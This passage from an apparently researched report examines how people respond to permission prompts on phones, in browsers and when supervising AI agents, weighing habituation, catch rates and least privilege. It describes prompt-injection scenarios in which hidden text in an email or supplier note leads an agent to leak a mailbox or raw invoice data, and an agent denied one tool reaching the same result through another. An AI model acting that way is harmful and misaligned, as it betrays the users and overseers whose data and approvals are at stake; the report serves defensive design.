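These matches come from hypothetical answers by a few dozen people, but later behaviour on real phones supports them. Android 10 added an option to allow location access only while the app was in use. About 11% of the participants in the larger study had that version, and two thirds of their location grants used the new option. They refused about the same share of location requests outright as people on older versions did (17% against 15%). Without the option, many of those who chose it would presumably have granted apps more access than they wanted.

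Participants in the same study said they would have preferred a temporary grant in 24% of the cases where they granted a permission, and they said so more often when they felt uncomfortable about granting it. Android 11 then added one-time grants for location, the microphone and the camera.

The manager who approves `forward_mailbox` on Tuesday is in a similar position. The approval is sound if the manager has just asked for the forwarding and is watching it happen, but not if the permission request comes while nobody is thinking about mailboxes.

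### Do explanations help?

Developers can add a sentence explaining why their app requests a permission. In the larger study, only 15% of apps explained at least one request. People refused 7% of the requests that came with an explanation and 15% of those that didn't.

That comparison probably overstates how much explanations reduce refusals. Some apps show their explanation in a separate window with a "Not now" button, and if the user presses it, the app never makes the official request. The study's refusal rates exclude these cases, although the researchers found 540 of them among the English-language messages alone. Adding them as refusals to the roughly 1,800 explained requests that did reach a decision would raise the refusal rate for explained requests to about 28%, well above the rate for unexplained ones. This calculation is rough, because one app may show the same message many times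 and some of the messages came from web pages, but it is enough to make the apparent halving of refusals unreliable.

An experiment avoids this problem, because the researcher decides who sees an explanation. *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) used interactive imitations of 30 real apps. Each app had four versions, which requested a permission either at launch or when the user reached the feature that needed it, with or without an explanation. The 473 participants, recruited online, each used four different apps, one in each version. They had a goal for each app, such as holding a conference call with colleagues, and said at the end whether they would grant the permission.

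Explaining a permission request multiplied the odds that people granted it by 2.7, and asking at the relevant moment multiplied them by 1.5. The predicted share of requests granted rose from 74%, for a request at launch with no explanation, to 92% with both. Explanations also made people feel better informed, especially at launch, when they had little other information. Good timing made them feel better informed only if there was no explanation. Explanations and good timing seem to serve partly the same purpose, telling people what the permission is for.

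Developers often requested permissions at launch and without an explanation. When the same team ran almost 8,000 popular apps automatically, 70% of the permission requests they found appeared at launch and 16% had an explanation. Their method found launch requests more easily than later ones, so 70% is probably too high. About half of the explanations said only that the app needed the permission, without saying why, or that the user had refused it.

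It is less clear that explanations improved the decisions. Participants risked none of their own data, and the researchers had already asked them about the permission before they opened the app. Most importantly, the researchers wrote honest explanations for every app, so the experiment could not show whether people would reject a false one. When asked afterwards, participants recalled at least part of the explanation in only 49% of cases. Explanations still raised the share of requests granted, so some of the effect may come from the mere presence of a reason. However, the effects were much the same among participants who recalled at least one explanation, so inattention can't account for all of it.

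The app's developer writes the explanation in a permission request, but 37% of participants thought it came from the phone's operating system. This matters because the explanations are not always true. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of about 83,000 Android apps that found a significant proportion of the stated purposes were wrong. Elbitar and colleagues recommend that every request include an explanation that names the developer as its author. They acknowledge that a phone would still need protection against developers who mislead.

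Users could place the same undeserved trust in a prompt that repeats a tool provider's description. Even an honest description of `forward_mailbox` fits both the handover and the theft, so it could make users more likely to approve either one.

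## What does repetition do to attention?

Three participants in Felt and colleagues' coffee-shop study said they had stopped reading Android's permission lists. A likely reason is habituation, a weaker response to a stimulus after repeated exposure. If habituation explains why people approve most requests, every harmless prompt an employee answers makes them less likely to read the one about `forward_mailbox`. But people may also have good reasons to approve nearly everything, and the approval rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

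### Three explanations for high approval rates

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes habituation as the result of an unconscious comparison. A person forms a mental model of a warning when they first see it, and the brain checks later warnings against that model. The closer the match, the less attention the person pays. Attention recovers at least partly after a break from the warnings. Habituation differs from habit, which is a learned action that follows a cue, such as clicking "Allow" as soon as a box appears. Habituation affects whether the person takes in the box at all. It can also carry over to a new stimulus, which is a problem for new tools because an agent's prompt about an unfamiliar tool may look just like its prompts about familiar ones.

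A second explanation is that most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who reads every request and never makes a mistake will still approve 99.9% of them. In the logs, that reviewer looks almost the same as one who approves everything.

It's also possible that reading warnings takes more time than it saves. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) considers an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes ten hours of each victim's time. That averages six minutes a year per user, so a precaution that takes each user more than about one second a day wastes more time than the attack does. Herley applies this reasoning to certificate errors, the warnings that browsers show when they cannot verify a website's identity. Herley found no evidence that one of these warnings had ever saved anybody from harm, and concluded that practically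 all of them were false alarms, which would make it sensible to ignore them.

The argument depends on the losses being small, and a leaked mailbox could be a large loss. Suppose one call in 10,000 would leak a mailbox, and each leak loses the company 1,000 hours of work. Six minutes of careful reading per call would then equal the expected loss, if reading always caught the leak. But the employee spends the six minutes, while the company suffers most of the loss. Herley describes a similar split in online fraud, where banks usually cover their customers' losses. Skimming may therefore be reasonable for the employee, even if the company would much rather they read carefully.

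All three explanations predict high approval rates. All three can also predict that people become less careful over time, since people may learn from experience that warnings are usually false or not worth reading. Any of them could therefore explain the decline in care that researchers have seen among people approving agent commands.

Two tests help to separate the explanations. The first is to include requests known to be harmful and measure how often people refuse them. If people refuse these but approve the harmless ones, their high approval rate is not a concern. The second is to change only how the warning looks. A new colour doesn't alter the risk or the time it takes to read the text, so if it makes people more careful, habituation was probably part of the problem.

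### Five days in a brain scanner

Vance and colleagues ran two experiments, the first of which measured attention directly. Fifteen people lay in a brain scanner at the same time each day for five days, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Every day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Each image appeared for three seconds, and participants rated how severe the warnings were. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the other half appeared in four versions, which added a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

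The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. People made an average of 9.1 fixations per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth, a fall of 19%. Activity in brain areas that process vision also fell as warnings repeated within a day. Both measures fell more slowly when the warnings' appearance varied.

Attention to the warnings recovered only partly overnight. Within a day, each repeat viewing of a warning reduced the number of eye fixations by about a quarter of a fixation, or roughly three quarters of a fixation by the fourth viewing. By the next morning, people had regained about 0.37 of a fixation, half of what they had lost. In the eye-tracking data, this recovery appeared to shrink over the week, though the brain scans did not clearly confirm it. Varying the warnings did not improve recovery.

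This experiment shows that attention declines, but it gives little evidence about decisions. Participants saw 160 warnings in about 15 minutes each day, far more than anyone normally sees, and had nothing to accept or refuse. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that a person might glance at a familiar warning, recognise it and still do the right thing.

### Three weeks of app warnings

The second experiment tested what people did. Students installed apps on their own phones from an app store that the researchers had built, though the students believed someone else ran it. Every weekday for three weeks, they had to choose three apps from a list of ten, install them and rank them. A permission warning appeared each time they tried to download an app.

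Students had instructions to reject any app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. They had to pass a quiz on this list before starting. They also knew that they might lose their course credit if they reviewed too many of these apps. This largely removes the comprehension problem that Felt and colleagues found.

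Of the 134 students who started, 102 took part on enough days to be included. They saw 7,248 warnings, about 4.7 per person per weekday, and 2,695 of these listed a forbidden permission. The warning always looked the same for 55 students, while for the other 47 its appearance changed each time, using 16 designs in all.

Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students who saw the fixed warning rejected 55%, while those who saw the varying warning rejected 76%. The overall rate fell to 64%.

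Students became less likely to reject a risky app as they saw more warnings. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of rejection halved about every 26 warnings when the warning stayed the same, or every five to six weekdays at the study's pace, and about every 58 warnings when it varied. The odds were about 2.2 times as high after a break of a day or more, but this estimate is very imprecise.

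These percentages are catch rates, because the researchers knew which apps were risky. Even at the start, they were slightly below the 91% needed for asking to beat default-deny in the earlier worked example. At these rates, the expected loss per new tool under asking would rise from 1.4*D* at the start to 4.6*D* after three weeks of fixed warnings, or 2.5*D* with varying ones. Under default-deny, it would be 0.99*D*.

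This decline may have occurred because nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they learned that the threat was empty. Vance and colleagues call this the "crying wolf" effect. Rejecting an app also took effort, since the student then had to find another. The high share of harmless requests can't explain the decline, because more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission and the students knew which permissions those were.

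But students in both groups had this same experience and started at the same rate. Only the warning's appearance differed, and they finished 21 percentage points apart. This is good evidence that habituation caused a large part of the decline, although some of the varying designs were animated and may also have slowed people down. The cause of the 11-point fall among students who saw varying warnings is less clear. They could have become used to the changes, stopped believing the warnings or grown tired of the task.

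### Warnings that most people heed

Other warnings work much better than one might expect from these results. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded people's responses to over 25 million real warnings in Firefox and Chrome. These full-page warnings appeared when a site seemed to spread malicious software (malware), seemed to be a fake built to steal passwords (phishing), or had a certificate error. The table shows how often people clicked through to the site anyway.

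| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all malware and phishing warnings are correct, so people should almost always heed them, and they usually did. Catch rates ranged from 77% to 93% in ordinary browsing outside the lab. The rate for Firefox's malware warning would exceed the 91% threshold from the worked example.

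These warnings are also rare. Chrome installations that displayed any malware warnings averaged fewer than three in about five weeks, while Vance's students saw almost five warnings a day. An operator shouldn't expect an agent's prompts to work as well as Firefox's malware warning if employees see dozens of them and nearly all are for harmless actions.

Certificate warnings are more like an agent's prompts, because many are false alarms. The large gap in click-through rates between the browsers has several possible causes. Firefox remembered by default that a user had accepted a faulty certificate, whereas Chrome showed the warning on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome for the same behavior. Chrome's repeated warnings may also have tired people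 out, but the data can't show how much this mattered. The Firefox figure for certificate errors also comes only from people testing a pre-release version.

Chrome users clicked through the most common certificate error most often and fastest. An untrusted issuer caused 56% of the warnings, and people ignored 82% of those, often in under two seconds. Expired certificates caused 18%, and people ignored 57% of those, taking slightly longer to do so. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue. Herley's explanation also fits: people may have learned that the most common error is usually a false alarm.

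Technical skill did not reliably make people more careful. Linux users, who are probably more technical than average, clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, even though Linux offers no special protection against phishing. But Linux users were more careful than Windows users with Chrome's malware warning. So a company whose agents are used mainly by developers shouldn't assume that its staff will read prompts closely.

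Surveys also suggest that habituation only partly explains how people respond to warnings and prompts. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018) surveyed over 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings they had just seen. Their reasons for heeding or ignoring a warning varied with the situation, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (Harbach, 2024) collected 25,706 responses about permission prompts in Chrome, and most people gave a rational reason for their decision.

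These surveys are weaker evidence against habituation than they seem. Vance and colleagues point out that people may not notice they have habituated, so they can't report it. People can also easily think of a sensible reason for clicking "Allow" after they have done it. Habituation probably does a lot of harm when similar prompts appear every day, and less when warnings are rare and usually right.

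### Showing fewer prompts

If repetition is the problem, one remedy is to ask less often, which Chrome has tried on a very large scale. *Shhh...be Quiet!* (2021) reports that notification requests made up 74% of Chrome's permission prompts and that desktop users granted only 10% of those requests. Chrome therefore began to replace some of the usual pop-ups with a small "quiet" prompt in the address bar. This is in effect default-deny with an easy override, because the website gets no permission unless the user opens the quiet prompt and grants it.

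Chrome tested the first version in a controlled experiment with 40 million users. Refusals fell by 22.5% on computers and 30% on Android phones, while grants fell by only 3.7% and 5%. People avoided many unwanted decisions and could still allow most of what they wanted. But Chrome's rules for when to use the quiet prompt covered few requests.

*Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader system, in which a model on the user's computer predicts whether the user is very unlikely to grant a request. The model's inputs are the user's answers to prompts over the last 28 days, the type of permission, and whether the user has just clicked or typed on the page. Chrome uses the model only after the user has seen at least four ordinary prompts in 28 days.

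In a sample of over 20 million desktop requests from June 2023, Chrome used the model for 43% of notification requests and 24% of location requests. It quieted 96% of those notification requests and 81% of those location requests, or about 41% of all notification requests and 19% of all location requests. Users granted only 1% of the quieted requests, which the researchers report as 99% precision.

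That figure makes the model look better than it probably is, because people can't grant a request they haven't noticed. In a Chrome survey of about 13,100 users, taken while a quiet prompt was on screen, 51% said they had not noticed it. In the half of the survey that asked about overriding the decision, 25% said they were very or extremely likely to allow the request, but only 40% picked a useful first step for doing so. Just 1.3% of the people invited took part, so these numbers are rough, but the true share of wrongly quieted requests is probably well above 1%. Even so, 84% of respondents in the other half found the feature at least moderately helpful, while 24% felt at least moderately uneasy about it, most often because they wanted more control.

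Chrome's results show that a system can remove many prompts without much complaint, but not that people read the remaining prompts more carefully. Harbach and colleagues expect quieting to reduce "prompt blindness", though they did not measure whether it does.

The method is also harder to apply to agents than it looks. Chrome's model predicts what a user would refuse, which works well for notification requests because people refuse most of them. If employees approve most of an agent's requests, a similar model would mainly learn which requests to approve without asking. Its mistakes could send the contents of a mailbox to a thief, whereas a mistake by Chrome's model makes someone miss a notification.

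A browser can also reduce prompts by remembering an earlier answer. Weinberger (2016), in *A Week to Remember*, compared six rules for how long a browser should remember that someone has ignored a certificate warning. Repeating a warning that the user believes is a false alarm damages trust in the browser, but remembering the answer forever makes a single mistake permanent. The field experiment ran for several months and found substantial differences between the rules.

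Chrome's developers now want fewer prompts. In *Discouraging the use of permission prompts* (2025), they urge designers of new browser features not to rely on a prompt for safety, and list alternatives.

### Making people look

Designers can also make prompts that people can't answer from memory. In a 2007 laboratory study reviewed by Vance and colleagues, Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón shuffled the positions of a warning's buttons. In risky situations, people ignored this warning less often than a conventional one.

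The review also covers two online experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that show why such measures might be necessary. In the first, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its message changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. In the second, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed a change immediately to about a third. Compared with Chrome's data, these experiments give more direct support for asking less often, because they measured whether people were still reading.

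Extra clicks seem to stop few people from bypassing a warning. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet people bypassed Chrome's more often. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and about 85% of the people who reached the last step completed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision and then click as many times as necessary, though they did not design their study to test this, and the browsers differed in other ways. A second "Are you sure?" button on `forward_mailbox` would probably add little protection. Requiring the manager to type the recipient's address might add more, because the manager would have to think about where the mailbox is going.

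Forcing people to look has only been tested in single sessions, so we don't know whether the benefit would last through a week of use. Chrome's quieting has worked for much longer, but its measured benefit is fewer interruptions. Varying the warning's appearance is the only one of these remedies shown to help people refuse harmful requests over several weeks, though the catch rate still fell. Each person saw only about 71 warnings in those weeks, and a busy agent set to ask before every call could produce that many in a day.

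## How do people supervising agents respond to requests?

Many agent systems rely on a person to stop a harmful tool call. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 15 of the 21 production agent systems it examined ask for approval while the agent works. In the largest controlled test of such approval, people blocked about one in seven dangerous commands. They did better in smaller studies where harmful requests were common, but none of those studies found a catch rate near the 91% that asking would need to beat default-deny in the earlier worked example.

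### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Claude Code used to ask users by default before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the company's case for replacing those prompts with an automated reviewer and includes a study of human reviewers.

A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

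Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command, whereas the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. With this many testers, chance could shift the human figure by only about two percentage points. In the worked example, a catch rate of 13.6% gives an expected loss of 8.7*D* per new tool, compared with 10*D* for warn-and-allow and 0.99*D* for default-deny. Asking people like these would therefore be only slightly better than letting every new tool run.

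Testers blocked the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they saw it early in a session, but about 5% of the time after answering 50 or more prompts, which reduces the odds of blocking to roughly a quarter. In Vance and colleagues' app-store experiment, students who always saw the same warning showed a similar decline in caution, but over three weeks instead of a single session.

The testers' decline is also weaker evidence of fatigue than the students'. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was randomized. If people who clicked quickly got through more prompts, they would make up more of the late group, and part of the decline would reflect that difference between the groups rather than fatigue.

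Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because the testers' catch rate was only 17% early on. Vance's students began at 87%, but they knew exactly which permissions to reject. The testers had no list to work from and no reason to expect a dangerous command.

People might do better or worse in their own work. A tester could reasonably think that nothing in a test environment is worth protecting, which would make the study's figure too low. But people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and a real attacker would probably disguise the command. The post does not list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product while it wanted customers to accept the automated reviewer.

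Willison (2026), who had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security for that year, readily accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He wanted more independent confirmation before accepting the company's separate results on prompt injection.

### Why people reject plans but approve prompts

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Bonné and colleagues found that phone users granted 84% of runtime requests, which makes their refusal rate about five times as high.

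Together with the tester study, the high approval rate suggests that refusals are weak evidence of danger, although the rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and users catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones. They would refuse about 30 of every 1,000 prompts, with only about a one-in-seven chance that the dangerous one was among them. An administrator who searched the refusals for signs of a harmful tool would mostly find commands that users disliked for other reasons.

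Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely than prompts. They probably do, but the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch unsafe plans. Someone may reject a safe plan because they want a different design or have thought of something to add.

A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the work in ordinary language, and the user already has an opinion about the work. Users also see plans less often than commands. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results. Much of the developers' effort therefore came before the agent asked for permission.

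Approving plans would help the mail company with only some problems. A manager who reads "forward the whole mailbox to the successor" can object to forwarding the whole mailbox or to sending it to the successor. But the theft two days later starts with a message that the agent reads while working, so forwarding the mailbox to a stranger would not be in any plan that the employee had approved.

### Standing rules that mostly said "ask"

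If people judge badly in the middle of a task, they might do better by deciding in advance. Yan, whose tool classifier came up earlier, tested this with 113 adults in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day that took about 11 minutes. The assistant sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were "overreach", meaning they went beyond what the person had asked for. A plain-language description of each action gave the data, recipient or amount involved.

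One group of 34 people allowed or denied each action. Another 44 had help from an automated reviewer, which let eight necessary actions run and passed the other ten, including all the overreach, to the person. The remaining 35 wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

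The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, 40%, compared with 60% for those who decided every action and 54% for those with the automated reviewer. After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who decided every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the rule-writers and the reviewer group was smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

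The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to a prompt, and participants approved most of the prompts they saw. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The table shows how often participants approved each overreach action when prompted.

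| Overreach action | People who decided every action | People who wrote rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
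| All seven | 40% | 67% |

These columns are not quite comparable because rule-writers saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask". Anyone who firmly objected to purchases could have written "never" and would then be missing from the purchase figures. But this explains only part of the difference. Even when everything that "never" rules blocked is counted as a refusal, the share of overreaching actions that ran was 60% for rule-writers and 40% for people who decided every action.

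Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already been careful. The experiment can't test this, but it casts doubt on the idea that they only needed fewer, better-chosen prompts. The automated reviewer cut the number of prompts from 18 to ten, and seven of those ten were overreach. Its users knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure, yet they still approved 46% of the overreach, slightly more than the people who saw every action.

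Participants often went against their own earlier views. Before the simulated day began, they said how an assistant should handle eight situations. The rule-writers between them then received 56 prompts for kinds of action they had personally said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24.

Choosing "ask" was still understandable. Participants did not know what the assistant would try to do, and "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. For private information, "never" would have stopped both overreach actions without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 chose it. An employee setting the rule for `forward_mailbox` would have the same reason to avoid "never", since somebody might need the tool one day.

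Five actions fitted none of the four categories: searching the inbox for trip confirmations, adding the trip to the calendar, correcting the time of an event, looking up the journey to the airport and drafting an itinerary. For rule-writers, the assistant's default was to run these actions automatically and tell the user afterwards. This did no harm because Yan wrote the script so that all five were necessary for the tasks, so the study doesn't show how often a real action outside the categories would be harmful. If reading private messages had fallen outside the categories, the assistant would have read them for all 35 people.

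Yan first assigned people to groups at random, but then recruited more for the rule-writing group alone because it was small. The extra recruitment probably didn't create the result, because among the 94 people from the random stage, the rule-writers were still 25.0 points below those who decided every action. However, only 16 of the 94 had written rules.

The larger limitation is that the study tested overreach, which is milder than an attack. Many people would be glad if an assistant called the airport for them, and nobody in the study could lose real money or data. The 60% block rate among people who decided every action is therefore a rough guide to how well people keep an assistant to its task, but not to how often they would block an attack.

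### What practitioners say they read and refuse

Developers who use agents at work describe much more caution than the tester study found. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Of these respondents, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, a third skim them, 32% check which file the request names, 25% look mainly at the command or title, and 21% approve by default. People could choose more than one answer. Most said they are more careful with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (77%) and with unexpected requests (64%).

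Nearly everyone (98%) was more willing to grant a request that only reads data, and over 80% were more willing when the access had clear limits or the agent worked in an isolated environment. About two thirds were less willing to let an agent delete files or do something that didn't fit the task. Respondents also named things they would never grant:

| Would never grant | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
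| Access to sensitive data | 62% |
| Access to email or other personal information | 59% |
| Administrator ("root") access | 56% |
| Deletion | 23% |

Many of these people would not connect an agent to their mail. But people who prefer read-only requests would still approve `search_messages`, which lets the agent read private mail that another tool could leak.

About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher, because people don't like to admit it. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. A deadline can have the same effect on someone who isn't tired of prompts. One developer said they had three hours to deliver something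 and decided not to read anything.

These findings are self-reported. The participants were volunteers who may have had unusually strong views about permissions, and the survey asked them to choose from answers drawn from the interviews. In Yan's experiment, people approved nearly half of the actions they had earlier ruled out, so some of the practitioners' "never" answers probably wouldn't hold in practice either. Their reports are more useful for showing what people try to look for when they have time.

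The interviews also revealed a problem that refusal rates don't measure. One developer refused several requests while an agent was fixing a fault. The agent stopped asking but continued the task, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents are meant to look for another method after a refusal. They suggest that users should be able to specify whether they are refusing one action or every action that would achieve the same result.

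### Why the catch rates differ

Two other studies asked people to judge a mixture of safe and harmful requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests when shown a conventional prompt, which gave only a short description of the action. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Across 409,000 decisions, players missed about a third of the threats.

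The table compares the four studies. The last column applies each catch rate to the worked example, in which default-deny costs 0.99*D*.

| Study | Share of requests to refuse | Catch rate | Expected loss under ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 14% | 8.7*D* |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Half | 45% | 5.6*D* |
| Yan, people who decided every action | 7 of 18 | 60% | 4.1*D* |
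| scalex.dev | About a third | 66% | 3.5*D* |

People caught the fewest harmful requests where such requests were rarest. This makes sense, because people who have just seen a threat look for the next one, and the game also warned its players about threats. Harmful requests are rare in real work, so Anthropic's low figure may be closer to what an operator should expect than the other three. But the studies differ in many other ways, including the people, the stakes and the kinds of harm. Within Yan's study, people did not become more suspicious when overreach made up a larger share of the prompts.

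The higher rates came partly from players who also blocked many safe commands. In the game, 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five of the safe commands. Some of the others who caught every threat had blocked everything, which in practice would soon bring the operator complaints.

People's decisions depend on the information they see as well as on their attention. Hossain and colleagues gave other groups progressively more evidence, up to a display that included the user's original instructions, the agent's earlier steps and the combined effect of the action. With that display, people approved 24% of the unsafe requests instead of 55%, and their median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. The analysis was exploratory and each group had only 20 people, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

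In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents tested the agents' work and looked at the results, but their checks missed the evidence that could have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A supervisor's feeling that a request has been checked is therefore poor evidence that it is safe.

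### What carries over from phones

The phone findings on attention apply well to agents. Felt and colleagues found that 17% of people looked at Android's install-time permissions, a page that was easy to pass without reading. An agent's prompt is hard to miss because it stops the work until someone answers. Most of Anthropic's testers still approved a clearly dangerous command, so stopping people does not ensure that they read the prompt.

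Repetition seems to have a similar effect. The evidence is weaker for agents, because no agent study has yet followed the same people for weeks, as Vance and colleagues did.

Whether a request fits the task may matter even more for agents than for phones. Cao and colleagues found that phone users refused unexpected requests more than twice as often as expected ones. Yan's participants distinguished much more sharply, and those who decided every action allowed 94% of the necessary actions but only 40% of the overreaching ones. They had just read what the assistant was supposed to do, and each prompt described the action in everyday words, which probably made the mismatch easier to see. Phone owners usually have to work out for themselves why an app is requesting a permission.

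This suggests that people help most by noticing when an action is unrelated to the task. That would help if the agent tried to forward a mailbox while someone was booking a meeting room, but much less during a real handover, when one unfamiliar address might be the only thing wrong with the request.

### What is different about agent requests

Agents ask for permission far more often than phone apps do. The phone users in Cao and colleagues' study each made roughly two permission decisions every three days. Anthropic says that Claude Code users had to make dozens or hundreds a day, so a developer could answer more requests in a morning than a phone user does in a month. Any decline that depends on the number of prompts will therefore happen much sooner with agents.

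Many people respond by switching the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. If users can turn the prompts off, an operator who chooses "ask" for every unmapped tool may therefore end up allowing those tools without even the warning that warn-and-allow provides.

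An agent's requests are also harder to understand than a phone app's. A phone permission has a fixed name, such as "microphone", and covers the same resource whichever app requests it, yet people still misunderstood these permissions. A coding agent may show a command that nobody has seen before. The same analysis of 290 reports found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, and the prompt doesn't show that code.

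Sometimes a harmful request looks normal. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool is allowed, the recipient is correct and the filename is unremarkable. To see the problem, the reviewer has to know what went into the file several steps earlier.

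An attacker has much more influence over an agent's request than over a phone's. Android fixes the meaning of a phone's request, so a dishonest app developer can at most add a misleading explanation. An agent's model chooses the tool and fills in the inputs. Michael and Roesner note that agents can take an arbitrary range of actions and unavoidably mix instructions with data. A stranger who plants text in an email can therefore influence the request the employee sees, including the filename and the apparent reason for sending the file. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that very few of its 303 participants noticed when hostile content had made their agent act against them, and that experts did worse in some scenarios.

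Denying a request is also less final with an agent than with a mobile app. If someone denies an app the microphone, the operating system keeps it off, but an agent denied one tool may reach the same result with another. If the company blocks `forward_mailbox`, a hijacked mail agent could still copy messages into a draft with `create_draft`. A person would still have to send the draft, but that might be the same employee, tired from approving prompts all day.

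Agents' users also include more professionals, but the results so far show little sign that professionals judge technical requests better. Anthropic describes its testers as professionals, and they had the lowest catch rate of any group in the four studies, although they also faced the rarest threats. Expertise may not help much when a developer has a deadline and the employer would bear most of the loss.

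People supervising agents at work may have an advantage over phone owners, who usually have nobody to help them decide. A company can have someone restrict an agent's tools before work begins. About half of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they already set such limits in advance, and 56% wanted finer control over what their agents can access.

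## What leads developers and operators to adopt least privilege?

Developers and administrators who set permissions in advance have more time than people answering prompts, and they usually know the software better. They still often grant more access than a task needs, partly because people complain when access is missing but usually not when it is excessive. Some developers cut back when warned that a permission is unusual, but most permissions stay at whatever level the system or a hurried person first set.

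### How common is over-privilege?

To measure over-privilege, researchers must work out which permissions a program needs, since its settings list only the ones it holds. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) presented Stowaway, a tool that does this for Android apps. Android's documentation gave the required permissions for only 78 of the functions that apps could call, so the researchers modified Android to log every permission check and ran automated tests on it. They found 1,259 functions that required a permission. Stowaway searched each app's code for these functions and flagged any permission the app requested but didn't seem to use.

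Stowaway flagged 323 of 900 apps (36%) as over-privileged. The researchers checked 40 other apps by hand and found that 39 of the 42 permissions Stowaway had flagged in them were unnecessary. Among the over-privileged apps that Stowaway could analyse fully, 56% had one unnecessary permission and 94% had four or fewer. Felt and colleagues took these low counts as a sign that developers were trying to follow least privilege but making mistakes.

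Cloud developers seem to grant far more. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) used a similar method on 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs short pieces of code on demand. It found that 47.7% of them had more permissions than their code seemed to need. The medians were nine permissions granted and one needed. The averages are much further apart because 184 applications used wildcards, patterns such as `s3:*` that allow every action in Amazon's storage service. One application had 3,110 permissions and needed seven.

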